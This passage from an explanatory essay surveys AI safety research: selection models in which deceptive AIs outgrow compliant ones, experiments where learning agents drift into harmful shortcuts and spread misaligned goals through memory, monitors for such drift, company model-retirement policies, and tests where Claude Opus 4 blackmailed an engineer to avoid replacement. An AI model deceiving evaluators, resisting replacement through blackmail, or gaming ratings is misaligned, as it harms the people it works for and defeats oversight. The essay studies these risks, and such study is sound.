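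In both versions, successors were exact copies of their parents. Eicher then allowed mutations, which replaced some inherited beliefs with others. Under the strongest selection, this raised the average test score from 0.698 to 0.962, because there was more variation to select from. But with mutations, stronger selection slightly lowered true value, from −0.058 to −0.083.

Finally, Eicher tried to improve the evaluation. Making evaluators gradually better at telling true value from apparent value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but it also lowered test scores by 0.101, and its effect on true value was uncertain. Changing the test to target common deceptive beliefs, without better evaluators, reduced true value by 0.060. Combining better evaluators, changing tests and mutation worked best, reducing the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raising true value by 0.122 with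 almost no change in test scores.

Eicher concludes that no single measure is enough. The experiments support this for the measures tried, but they don't show that all three are necessary, because Eicher did not test them in pairs. For example, better evaluators and mutation might have done as well without changing tests. The exact numbers depend on invented clusters and on beliefs that act independently, so they can't predict how often real models will deceive. The finding about test scores is probably more general, since a score that measures apparent value can't by itself show how far apparent value differs from actual value.

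### Breeding or natural selection

Harris and Eicher both treat human choices as selection, but writers disagree about whether such choices resemble natural selection or the breeding of domestic animals. Hendrycks compares them to natural selection, which requires only that individuals differ, that some leave more successors than others, and that successors resemble their parents. AI models can meet all three conditions, so Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish AIs, meaning ones that preserve themselves and gather resources and power at people's expense.

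Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding meets the same three conditions. Breeders have produced many gentle and obedient dogs by keeping aggressive ones from reproducing, even though the dogs compete to be chosen. Biologists usually count animals as domesticated if people control their reproduction. AI models are domesticated in this sense, because companies decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by copying itself and outcompeting rivals. Boudry and Friederich stress that a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe, since people have also bred fighting dogs and an army could select AIs for their ability to kill.

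Boudry and Friederich argue persuasively against the idea that competition alone must produce selfishness, but their argument is weaker on deception. An AI that understood how people choose models might hide its selfishness to be chosen. They answer that this objection assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. They add that a truly Darwinian account would need deception to build up over many generations without the designers effectively selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

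The flawed test gives one possible reason. It requires only that some faults are harder for the test to detect than others, even if no model has selfish intentions. Boudry and Friederich themselves quote Darwin's observation that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", and AI developers have the same limitation. In the 2026 essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that AI companies respond to deception by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases. They can do this only for deception they have found.

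In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Their main objection to comparing AIs with domestic animals, quoted in Boudry's essay, is that developers select AIs for intelligence, which may erode the advantage that lets people stay in control. Farmers select for traits such as milk or fur, which have little effect on whether they can control the animal. Müller and colleagues also point out that anyone can copy and modify an openly available model, so a developer that selects for obedience can't ensure that later users will do the same.

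Boudry answers that selection by thousands of breeders is still breeding, and that their different tastes make it less likely that all AIs will develop the same dangerous traits. Boudry also points to chess programs, which have become far better than people at chess without becoming harder to control. The point about many breeders is fair, but the chess example is weak, because a chess program can only choose moves. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had tools that let them act on other people's computers. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) supports Boudry's side by arguing that language models lack the drive for self-preservation that natural selection gave living things. But selection can spread a trait whether or not the model has any such drive.

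Both sides agree that natural selection would be dangerous if AIs copied themselves without human supervision. Boudry expects this to happen eventually but thinks defenders could contain such systems, much as they contain computer viruses. In practice, the two sides therefore disagree about how well human choice works while people still control which models spread.

In Lo and Zhao's main model, an aligned action helps people but uses resources that a lineage could have spent on its own growth. Copies of an AI model share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can disable them all. If people then preferentially restore the copies that helped them, alignment acts as insurance against such failures, and selection can favour it despite the lost growth.

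The benefit depends on how accurately people choose which copies to restore. Suppose a shared failure occurs in 2% of generations, alignment reduces a copy's growth by 5%, and the AIs can't restore themselves. If people always restore aligned copies and never the others, selection favours a lineage that acts in an aligned way 40% of the time. If they choose correctly 90% of the time, this falls to about 28%. Below about 78% accuracy, selection favours a lineage that never acts in an aligned way.

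Lo and Zhao then consider direct penalties. People evaluate each AI and reduce its growth if they judge it to be self-directed, meaning that it acts only for its own growth. Of the four types of AI, self-directed ones accept the risk of a penalty, compliant ones behave as people want, display types only appear to comply, and escape types spread outside human control. In the paper's example, compliance reduces growth by 10%, display by 15% and escape by 20%, and evaluators misjudge self-directed and compliant AIs 10% of the time. The table shows each type's growth relative to an AI with no such reductions or penalties.

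| Growth lost as a penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Selection favours compliance only when the penalty for AIs judged non-compliant is between about 12% and 56%. If the penalty is weaker, AIs gain by ignoring people's wishes. If it is stronger, compliant AIs lose so much when they are misjudged that AIs that only look compliant grow faster. Human control of reproduction can therefore produce deceptive AIs even if no AI plans to deceive.

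The numbers are illustrative, and the penalty model assumes that display always fools the evaluators. Under the model's formula, compliance would beat display even with the maximum penalty if evaluators misjudged 5% of AIs instead of 10%. But if looking compliant took less effort than complying, no penalty would make compliance the fastest-growing type.

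## Noticing misalignment in a system that keeps changing

Release test results apply to a frozen model until the next version comes out. If a system keeps learning, its results gradually become out of date, and it is hard to know how quickly.

### How a release test goes out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines how its continually updated CodeBot could change over six months without anyone attacking it. At release, CodeBot refuses to write malware and knows little about exploiting security flaws. It then works with security researchers, who discuss such flaws for good reasons, and it becomes more knowledgeable than its test results suggest. Some users push back when it refuses a request, and many of them have a legitimate purpose. If CodeBot learns from whether users are satisfied, it will learn to give in more often. It may also learn to recognize the formal, systematic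 questions that testers ask and answer them more cautiously than ordinary requests.

Evaluators can repeat the tests as the system changes, but a system that learns from everything may also learn from the tests and get better at passing them. They can avoid that by testing a copy or switching off learning during the test. It is harder to test how a system will behave once it has a long memory. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that when an agent has worked for months, later entries in its memory depend on what it did about earlier ones. Testers can write an artificial memory of the same length before release, but they would struggle to reproduce those chains of events.

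Automatic monitors for a system in use can also go out of date. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that developers calibrate them on the released version. Once the system has changed, a monitor may flag requests that the system now handles correctly, or miss faults that the released version never had.

### Three ways the system's aims may shift

The changes discussed so far affect what a system knows and how readily it refuses requests. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also describes three ways a system's aims could change.

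The system may learn to pursue whatever its work rewards. Developers choose the training tasks before release and can remove those that teach bad habits, but a system that keeps learning after release is also trained by its job, which nobody selected with alignment in mind. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and people whose success depends on engagement figures may drift towards content that grabs attention. An agent that learned from the same figures could easily do the same. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) tested this with agents that could earn more by breaking the rules they had learned in training. Initially aligned models moved towards unaligned behaviour, and in groups of agents, successful rule-breaking spread by imitation.

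A system may also revise its values by reflecting on them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls it "value systematization" when an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Utilitarians, for example, start from roughly the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about total welfare. An AI that aims to be helpful, honest and harmless might notice that these aims conflict and rank one above the others. A change in an AI's beliefs about the world could also lead it to revise its values. An AI that valued conscious welfare might conclude that consciousness doesn't exist, and then have to decide what, if anything, it still valued.

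A learning system that questions its goals can carry its conclusions from one session to the next. Some researchers doubt that AIs will question their main goals, since an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether it is worth reaching. The essay argues, however, that planning already involves questioning subgoals, and that developers may deliberately encourage reflection. Anthropic, for instance, hopes that Claude will examine its values and come to endorse them. This mechanism is more speculative than drift through rewards, because the case for it rests largely on analogies with human philosophers.

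Finally, values may spread through shared memory, since anything one agent records there can influence the others. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, by Alex Mallen, warns that updates to long-term memory could turn an initially aligned AI into a consistent schemer, meaning one that secretly pursues its own aims. It argues that values concerning long-term influence are the most likely to spread, because an AI that holds them has a reason to pass them on. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers gave one agent a misaligned goal, which passed to a later agent through persistent memory in 71% of runs. When another model audited the memory, the goal passed on in 34% of runs.

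One reader of the Redwood essay objected that selection among written memories is probably weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning, and that if training hasn't produced power-seeking values, a collection of notes is very unlikely to. That is a fair point about where such values would come from, but it is less reassuring when one agent already has a value, which is the case the 71% figure covers.

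### Why safety training no longer comes last

Developers usually do safety training near the end of a model's training, so no later training undoes it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage and argues that learning after release removes it. Catastrophic forgetting can also affect safety training, because the weights that make a network refuse harmful requests also hold its other abilities.

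The same applies to the dangerous knowledge that some developers filter out of the pretraining text. A frozen model that later finds it can use only what it can absorb in one session, whereas a learning system could build on it for months. The learning system could also find out how the latest safeguards work, if it had access to that information.

The argument is strongest for systems whose weights change. If only the memory changes, the safety training remains intact, though the notes may conflict with it. Developers could also make safety training the last step again by repeating it before release. The essay suggests a little character training each day, which teaches a model a stable personality and values, before the updated system goes back into service. This would be closer to Composer's arrangement, where a company checks each update before users get it.

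### Agents that became less safe as they learned

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the first broad set of experiments on this problem. The experiments covered four parts of an agent that can change with experience: the model's weights and the agent's memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). Changes to the last three leave the model's weights fixed.

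| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safe responses to harmful requests | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful coding requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful coding requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

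In the experiments that changed model weights, models trained themselves on tasks they had largely written or chosen. All of them became less safe, although the self-written training data contained nothing openly harmful. Tests at every tenth step of a 200-step run showed safety declining gradually. One agent that operated a computer also stopped avoiding phishing sites. However, some of these models came straight from pretraining, so they probably had little safety training to lose. A short round of safety training afterwards recovered only part of the loss.

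Shao and colleagues tested memory by having a coding agent work through real software problems for three rounds and write down the strategies that had helped. When it could see those notes, the agent refused barely half of harmful requests, down from nearly all. The researchers then told it to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, which helped somewhat.

A second memory experiment used 40 invented cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the memory showed that a shortcut had earned good ratings, such as giving refunds to customers who hadn't asked for one. Seven leading models took harmful shortcuts in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the memory. Telling them to make their own decisions lowered this to 51.4%. The researchers wrote the memories to make the shortcut tempting, so these figures measure how susceptible the models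 are to such memories, not how often they arise.

A simulation of 100 rounds of customer service came closer to ordinary use. The agent's behaviour was stable until it suddenly got much worse at round 60. The logs showed that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings.

In the experiments on tools, agents were given 25 pairs of tasks. An agent could write a tool for the first task and reuse it for the second, where a flaw would matter more. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks on average, ranging from 56% to 76%. The experiments didn't compare them with agents that started afresh each time, so some of this is the ordinary insecurity of code written by AI. But a flaw in a saved tool can recur every time the agent uses it. Agents were also poor at noticing malicious code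 hidden in software from the internet. The best of six models refused to adopt it only 7.3% of the time, though this rose to 69.0% when it was instructed to check for safety.

A program spent 20 rounds searching for the best workflow for an agent solving coding problems. In the winning design, the agent wrote three answers and combined them. The combining step favoured the most detailed answer, which is often the most harmful one when the request is harmful, even though the design looks innocuous. Adding a safety reminder to that step made only a small difference.

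### Later tests with better comparisons

If an agent behaves less safely after learning, the cause could simply be that the model has more text to read. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents built up memories from harmless tasks only, then received harmful requests. In a control condition, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the share of harmful web-browsing requests that the agents carried out.

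| Model | No memories | Harmless memories | Extra text of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the memories therefore caused most of the rise. The memories were records of completed tasks, and they seem to have made the agents more inclined to act than to refuse. Retrieving more memories at once made the agents less safe, though each memory was harmless by itself. Safety did not recover in runs of more than 800 steps.

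Some of the change was in the agents' ability rather than their willingness. Zhao and colleagues examined cases where memories had turned a safe outcome into an unsafe one. In household tasks, between 18% and 39% of these cases, depending on the model, happened because the memories had helped the agent produce output in the right format. Those agents had been safe partly because they were incompetent. Adding memories of refusals kept agents safer but also made them refuse more harmless tasks.

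*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each learning agent with an otherwise identical one that couldn't learn. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. The learning agents completed 47.2% of later tasks, compared with 35.7% for the others, but behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests. For example, one wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only when someone asked it to. The researchers had selected those 720 tests to include only ones on which the agents that couldn't learn behaved safely.

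Counting every version of the tests that the researchers tried gives a fairer comparison. The learning agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and the agents that never change failed in 833 of 3,435 (24%), so an agent can fail often without changing. The gap may be smaller in ordinary use, because the tests came from a search for cases where learning causes harm.

A system may keep a fault even after later harmless experience. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on hyperagents, which edit their own improvement procedure. Misleading tasks led one hyperagent to adopt an instruction to skip a standard security check. Its successors kept the instruction and wrote insecure code, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. The survey also finds that most studies follow a system for only a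 short time and seldom measure ability, safety and human oversight together. There is good evidence that learning can weaken safety, but nobody knows how a year of learning would affect it.

### Predicting where a value will end up

In many training methods, a model writes several answers, a judge picks the best ones, and the model trains on them. Repeating this can shift the model's values even if nobody intends it. Experiments in 2026 on "value dynamics", the study of how values change in such loops, tested whether the shift is predictable.

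The researcher first gave two small open models, with 4 billion and 7 billion weights, an unusual value. One kind of model preferred risky gambles, and another described itself as a writer of insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt, a judge kept two, and the model trained on them. The researcher then used a separate set of prompts to measure the value on a scale from 0 to 1. The model kept each round's changes regardless of this measurement, so they accumulated.

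Two quantities from each round turned out to matter. Spread is the standard deviation of the value among the six answers. Agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value. Their product estimates how far the judge's choices differ from the average answer:

average of kept answers − average of all answers ≈ spread × agreement

This is the selection term of the Price equation again, with answers as the units. If the answers average 0.40 for risk-taking, with a spread of 0.20 and an agreement of 0.5, the kept answers should average about 0.50. The simplest forecast is that training will move the model's value to that level, after which we repeat the calculation.

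This method predicted the final value from first-round measurements alone with an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 when assuming no change. Most of the movement came in the first few rounds. When the researcher added random variation to the forecast, 89% of the final values fell within a range meant to contain 80% of them, so the range was slightly too wide. Adjusting either of the two quantities also seemed to steer the value, though the evidence is a single experiment for each. In one run where the answers had become nearly identical, adding answers from the original model restored the spread, and the value began to move again. In another, a judge that always preferred caution reversed a strong preference for risk.

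Most of the remaining error came from the judge's agreement with the value, which depends on the answers being judged, and those change during training. In one group of runs that differed only in their random numbers, some went up and others went down. The method also requires someone to know which value to measure, so a developer could use it to detect that a model is becoming reckless only if they thought to look for recklessness.

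### Testing the path as well as the starting point

Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to follow a system's behaviour over time, ideally by testing it after every change. That is impractical when each customer's copy learns separately, because a company with 100,000 customers and daily updates would have to run 100,000 sets of tests a day.

They propose two tools instead. The first is a sandbox, a controlled setting in which many copies of the system go through long series of sessions before release. Evaluators can script the sessions, simulate users who react to what the system does, or let the system choose its own next task. At regular intervals, they switch off its learning and test it. The results show what kinds of behaviour the system can develop, and how likely ordinary use or deliberate manipulation is to produce them.

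The second tool is a monitor that forecasts drift. Each sandbox run supplies examples of a state, the experiences that followed and the resulting behaviour. The monitor can learn from these to predict how a deployed copy will change. Ideally it would also report the uncertainty of each prediction and warn when a copy is becoming hard to predict.

Small versions of the sandbox already exist. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) copies an agent's memory or skills at six points during learning and tests each copy on tasks the agent hasn't seen. It measures ability and cost, but not values.

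Pacchiardi and colleagues admit that both tools might fail. Forecasts work only if similar systems with similar experiences stay similar. In a chaotic system, like the weather, tiny differences grow exponentially. If the difference between two copies doubled every session, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten sessions. The value-dynamics runs that diverged because of random numbers may be a mild example of this.

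A learning system may also have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour that it tends to settle into and rarely leaves. Every sandbox run might settle into a harmless pattern even though a rare series of experiences would lead to a harmful one, so no number of good runs can prove that a harmful pattern doesn't exist. The customer-service agent may be an example, since it would have looked stable in tests during its first 50 rounds.

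No one knows yet whether real systems behave like this, so the paper recommends testing today's simpler learners. It also recommends designing systems that are easier to predict. Developers could choose update rules that bring similar states closer together, limit how much a system learns before someone tests it again, or have it pause automatically when the forecasts become unreliable. All of this is voluntary, so a developer in a hurry might skip it.

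### The case that a lasting system is easier to watch

A system that keeps learning also leaves evidence that a frozen model doesn't. If it stores what it learns as text, people and monitoring programs can read that memory as well as the system's actions and written reasoning. A filter can check what the system retained instead of everything it saw. What the system chooses to write down may also be evidence of its aims. An honest system that remembers its past actions can explain them better than one that has forgotten them.

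Some evidence suggests that such monitoring works. Das and colleagues found that their agents' written reasoning changed as the agents became less safe, for example by keeping unsupported claims more often. A monitor built on these signs caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 55% when it had changed its tools, because the reasoning can look normal when the fault is inside the tool.

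A continuous record can also show when a fault began. Suppose a company saves a system's state every night for 1,024 nights, and the last state has a fault that the first didn't. If the fault persisted once it appeared, testing the middle state shows which half it began in, and halving the remaining nights in the same way identifies the night in ten tests. The log for that day may then reveal the cause, just as the customer-service logs led to one badly judged refund. When a company replaces a model after six months, by contrast, the data, training methods and design may all change at once. The developer can search the checkpoints saved during training in the same way, but they don't cover anything after release.

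The record can include a running measure of drift. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) calculates an index at every improvement cycle from changes in the meaning, wording, format and overall pattern of a model's output, and stops the process if the index passes a threshold. A harmless new format would also raise the index, so someone still has to judge whether a change is bad.

The last advantage is speed. A system that can learn from a day's work might also learn from a correction the same day, while users of a frozen model may have to wait months for the next version or rely on an extra line in its instructions. Pu and colleagues had a model write its own safety exercises from a developer's rules and grade its own answers. One round of this improved its safety in tests without reducing its general ability, so self-training doesn't have to make a model less safe. But a method that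 teaches new skills well may not teach values as well, and the remedies that Shao and colleagues tried recovered only part of the safety lost through learning.

These advantages depend on how the system stores what it learns and how far it can move from the version that testers examined.

| Advantage | Does it require memory in text? | Does it require bounded changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading what the system has learned | Yes, or some other form that people can interpret | No, but a small memory is easier to check |
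| Finding when a fault began | No, saved states are enough, though text may also reveal the cause | No |
| Correcting a fault quickly | No, but it is easier to confirm in text that the fault is gone | No, though a small change is probably easier to reverse |
| Relying on the test at release | No | Yes |

An agent with frozen weights and a short, readable memory has most of these advantages, and it may be easier to monitor than a series of models whose training nobody outside the company can inspect. A system that changes its own weights without limit loses most of them, but people can still compare its earlier and later states if someone saves copies.

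Readable text has limits too. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, a reviewer who read the memories one at a time would have found nothing wrong with any of them, because the harm came from their combined effect on the agent. Text is also easy to copy, which helps a bad value spread. Capping a memory's size doesn't limit its influence. The customer-service agent went wrong because of one simple rule about refunds that would fit on a single line.

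## How companies retire and preserve models

When a new model replaces an old one, the old one still exists. How long people can keep using it, and whether anyone could run it again later, depends on the company that made it. Companies usually deprecate a model first, which means announcing that they will withdraw it, and then retire it, which means ending access. Neither step necessarily destroys the weights.

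### Notice and time in service

Businesses mostly use commercial models through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released Claude model. OpenAI promises six months' notice for its general models and three for specialized versions, but may withdraw a preview with only two weeks' notice. Google sets a retirement date once the next stable version is out and stops accepting new users a month before that date.

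In practice, notice periods have become shorter. Anthropic gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3, but every notice since December 2025 has been between 60 and 62 days. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice for the last versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, half its own minimum for general models. Its policy allows exceptions for safety or compliance, but OpenAI mentioned neither in the schedule. Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March 2026, 11 days after announcing the shutdown.

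The table shows how long some models stayed in service. Each count runs from the date in the model's name, or from its release if the name has no full date, to the end of ordinary access. The release dates for GPT-4 and GPT-5.3 Chat come from endoflife.date, a site that tracks software lifespans.

| Model | Start | End of access | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
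| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | March 2026 | 36 |
| o1 | December 2024 | October 2026 | 22 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 (scheduled) | 16 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | March 2026 | August 2026 | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, first version | May 2024 | May 2025 | 12 |
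| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | October 2026 | 2 |

The figures can be off by a few weeks because the date in a model's name may be earlier than its release. Opus 3, for example, has a February date in its name but came out in March.

A list of retired models also makes recent service lives look shorter than they are, because it leaves out models still in service. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, is still running after more than 17 months. At Anthropic, though, service lives do seem to have shortened. The three Claude 3 models lasted 17 to 25 months. Of the seven Claude models with 2025 dates in their names, six have retired or are scheduled to retire after 12 to 15 months. The seventh, Haiku 4.5, is still in service after 14 months.

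Replacement is fairly gradual for customers. In early December 2026, Anthropic listed 16 models as active, so a customer could run an old model beside several of its successors before choosing. Retirement is more abrupt because requests to a retired Claude model fail, although Amazon and Google also sell some Claude models on their own schedules.

Google sometimes redirects requests to a newer model instead of returning an error message. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, at an introductory price that was supposed to last until the end of the year, but by October 8 it was sending all requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An error message would have interrupted the service, but customers would have noticed it. With the redirect, a customer who had tested one frozen model was now using another, perhaps without knowing it. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in most of its runs in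 Gray Swan's tests. The older model may have cheated just as often, so the switch didn't necessarily make matters worse, but customers had no chance to check first.

### Versions that customers trained themselves

Some customers fine-tune a company's model on their own data. OpenAI retires these versions together with the model they came from. When it shut down several old models on October 23, 2026, it also removed the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and recommended newer base models in their place.

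A customer would normally repeat the fine-tuning on the newer model, but OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Organizations that had never used it lost access in May 2026, and the remaining customers can't start new training after January 6, 2027. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 stop working eight days later, when it will be too late to start training replacements.

Information that a system has stored as text is easier to carry over to a new model. Anthropic advises people who are losing a familiar model to turn on memory and let Claude search their past chats, so that the new model can pick up their preferences. The notes that coding agents keep also outlast the model that wrote them.

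### What Anthropic promised to keep

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models that Anthropic uses heavily internally. It doesn't cover the many checkpoints and rejected candidates that training produces.

Anthropic also said it would interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and record any preferences about future models, but it did not promise to act on them. In a trial run, Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses were mostly neutral about its retirement but included requests for a standard interview process and more help for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page.

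The company gave four reasons for these steps. Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable, and researchers still have a lot to learn from old models. Some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Finally, and most speculatively, models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Anima Labs, a research group that campaigns against retirement, replies that old models need less computing power as their users leave, and that Amazon's customers could pay in advance for dedicated machines to run them. It also points out that when Anthropic deprecated the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model was more popular than many newer ones on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different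 companies' models. This is good evidence that Anthropic doesn't wait for demand to disappear, but weaker evidence that retirement saves nothing, since a popular old model occupies hardware that a new one could use.

OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, so it presumably keeps at least some old weights. Neither OpenAI nor Google promises in its notice policy to keep them. Google describes retired models on its cloud service as "permanently deactivated", which could be true whether or not it keeps a copy.

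Keeping weights could also be dangerous. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, imagines that a released model turns out to be extremely good at designing biological weapons. Thieves might steal its stored weights, or an AI might copy them out, so the company should be free to delete them. Anthropic did not mention such an exception in its promise. For most retired models the extra risk is small, because the same company is running more capable ones on machines connected to the internet. But this reasoning does not cover Haggstrom's case, in which the company withdraws a model because it is too capable. As a compromise, one reader suggested keeping such a model offline for a limited time so that safety researchers could study it, and then deleting it.

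### Claude Opus 3

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. Anthropic retired it on January 5, 2026, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users of the Claude app can still choose it and that others can apply for API access. Anthropic kept the model available because many users and researchers were fond of it, but did not promise to do the same for later models.

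In its retirement interview, Opus 3 described itself as "at peace with my own retirement" and said it hoped its "spark" would live on in later models. When asked about its preferences, it said it was interested in sharing its reflections outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog, and Opus 3 agreed. Anthropic planned to review the essays but not edit them, and to post them weekly for at least three months.

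Anthropic acknowledges that the context of an interview can bias a model's answers. Opus 3's enthusiasm for a blog is weak evidence of a lasting wish, because the interviewer proposed the idea. Continued access to Opus 3 is more useful, whatever the model's inner life may be, because researchers can keep testing it and users don't have to give it up.

### How users kept GPT-4o in service

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and updated the version in ChatGPT in April 2025. Users who tried the update before its release had liked it, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with nearly anything they said.

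On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and the company soon brought GPT-4o back as a "legacy model". It stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026.

The API versions had separate schedules. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced in November 2025 that it would remove the chat version, and removed it on February 17, 2026. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI was encouraging developers to move to GPT-5.1. OpenAI removed the original May 2024 version in October 2026 and is due to remove the last two versions on January 14, 2027. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *With gpt-4o being deprecated*, one customer quoted a promise that the models would remain in the API and asked why the chat version already had a shutdown date.

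Haggstrom thinks the protesters were wrongly attached to a servile personality that may have reinforced their prejudices. If so, the trait that OpenAI tried to reduce also helped the model survive. This required only that users liked GPT-4o enough to complain, not that the model had any wish to stay in service. Developers may select against flattery while users select for it, and a company that loses customers over a retirement has a strong reason to give in.

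The protests don't show how much of the attachment was due to flattery, though. OpenAI had also removed the model abruptly, and some people had probably just got used to working with it. The attachment delayed the replacement but didn't prevent it.

Google faced similar complaints about Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users*, a thread on its developer forum, customers begged the company to keep the model, and one noticed that Google had removed its shutdown date. In September 2026, Google said that past users could keep the 2.5 models until further notice, but new users could not have them. It said this was to manage capacity, so the complaints may not have influenced the decision. Past users may not keep access for long, because Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* lists a Google notice dated December 1 about upcoming deprecations and automatic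 routing that affects the 2.5 models.

### How models react to replacement in tests

In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 as an office assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails showing that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The researchers designed the test to leave it little choice but to accept replacement or resort to blackmail. According to the system card, Anthropic's published report on the model, Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs even when the new system shared its values.

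Opus 4 resisted replacement more often when its successor had different values. Salib's argument predicts this, since a successor with different values would pursue different goals. But the argument doesn't explain why the model so often resisted a successor that shared its values. The model may have been protecting its own existence, or imitating the many stories in which a threatened machine fights back.

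Anthropic then tried a similar scenario with its own and other companies' models. This time the plans of the company in the scenario also conflicted with the goal it had given the model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both chose blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

These rates come from situations built to make blackmail tempting, so they are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. When Opus 4 had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as pleading with the people in charge. The models could do harm only because the researchers had given them control of an email account. A chatbot without such tools could object to its replacement but couldn't do much to stop it.

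The evidence on newer models is thinner. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 no longer showed some of the bad reactions to threatened retraining that earlier models had shown. But a good result on a well-known scenario is only moderately reassuring, because descriptions of it may be in the training data and the model may recognize the test. Newer models also still misbehave as agents, even if they have stopped resisting replacement. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) refers back to the blackmail experiments and describes four further failures in newer models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

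In response, Anthropic trains models to view replacement more positively. It also tries to make retirement less objectionable by keeping the weights and recording the models' preferences. Haggstrom objects to this second approach, arguing that if a company has to adopt a policy because the opposite might provoke an AI into dangerous behaviour, it should never have released that AI. This is a sensible standard for new releases, but it doesn't help a company decide what to do about a model already in use. Keeping weights is also a small concession, because it costs little and has other benefits.

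### The argument that deprecation harms alignment

Starlight (2026) argues in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* that retiring models against their expressed wishes also creates problems for aligning later ones. Starlight wrote the essay on behalf of Anima Labs, but the group's founders did not review it before publication.

The argument starts from what models say about their own retirement. Anima Labs has published 630 interviews with 14 Claude models, and reports that all the models preferred to continue, whatever the interviewer's attitude. In one interview, Claude Opus 4 described "a tightening" at the thought of stopping. Starlight says newer models object considerably less than older ones, but regards this as a bad sign because they may have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company in ways that damage them.

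In its longer case against deprecation, Anima Labs argues that how companies treat current models might affect later ones, because each generation learns from text by and about earlier ones. If that text shows companies ignoring what models say they want, later models may learn that people are unreliable partners and that it is safer to hide their preferences. Training a model not to express a desire for self-preservation would also make the desire harder to detect if it remained.

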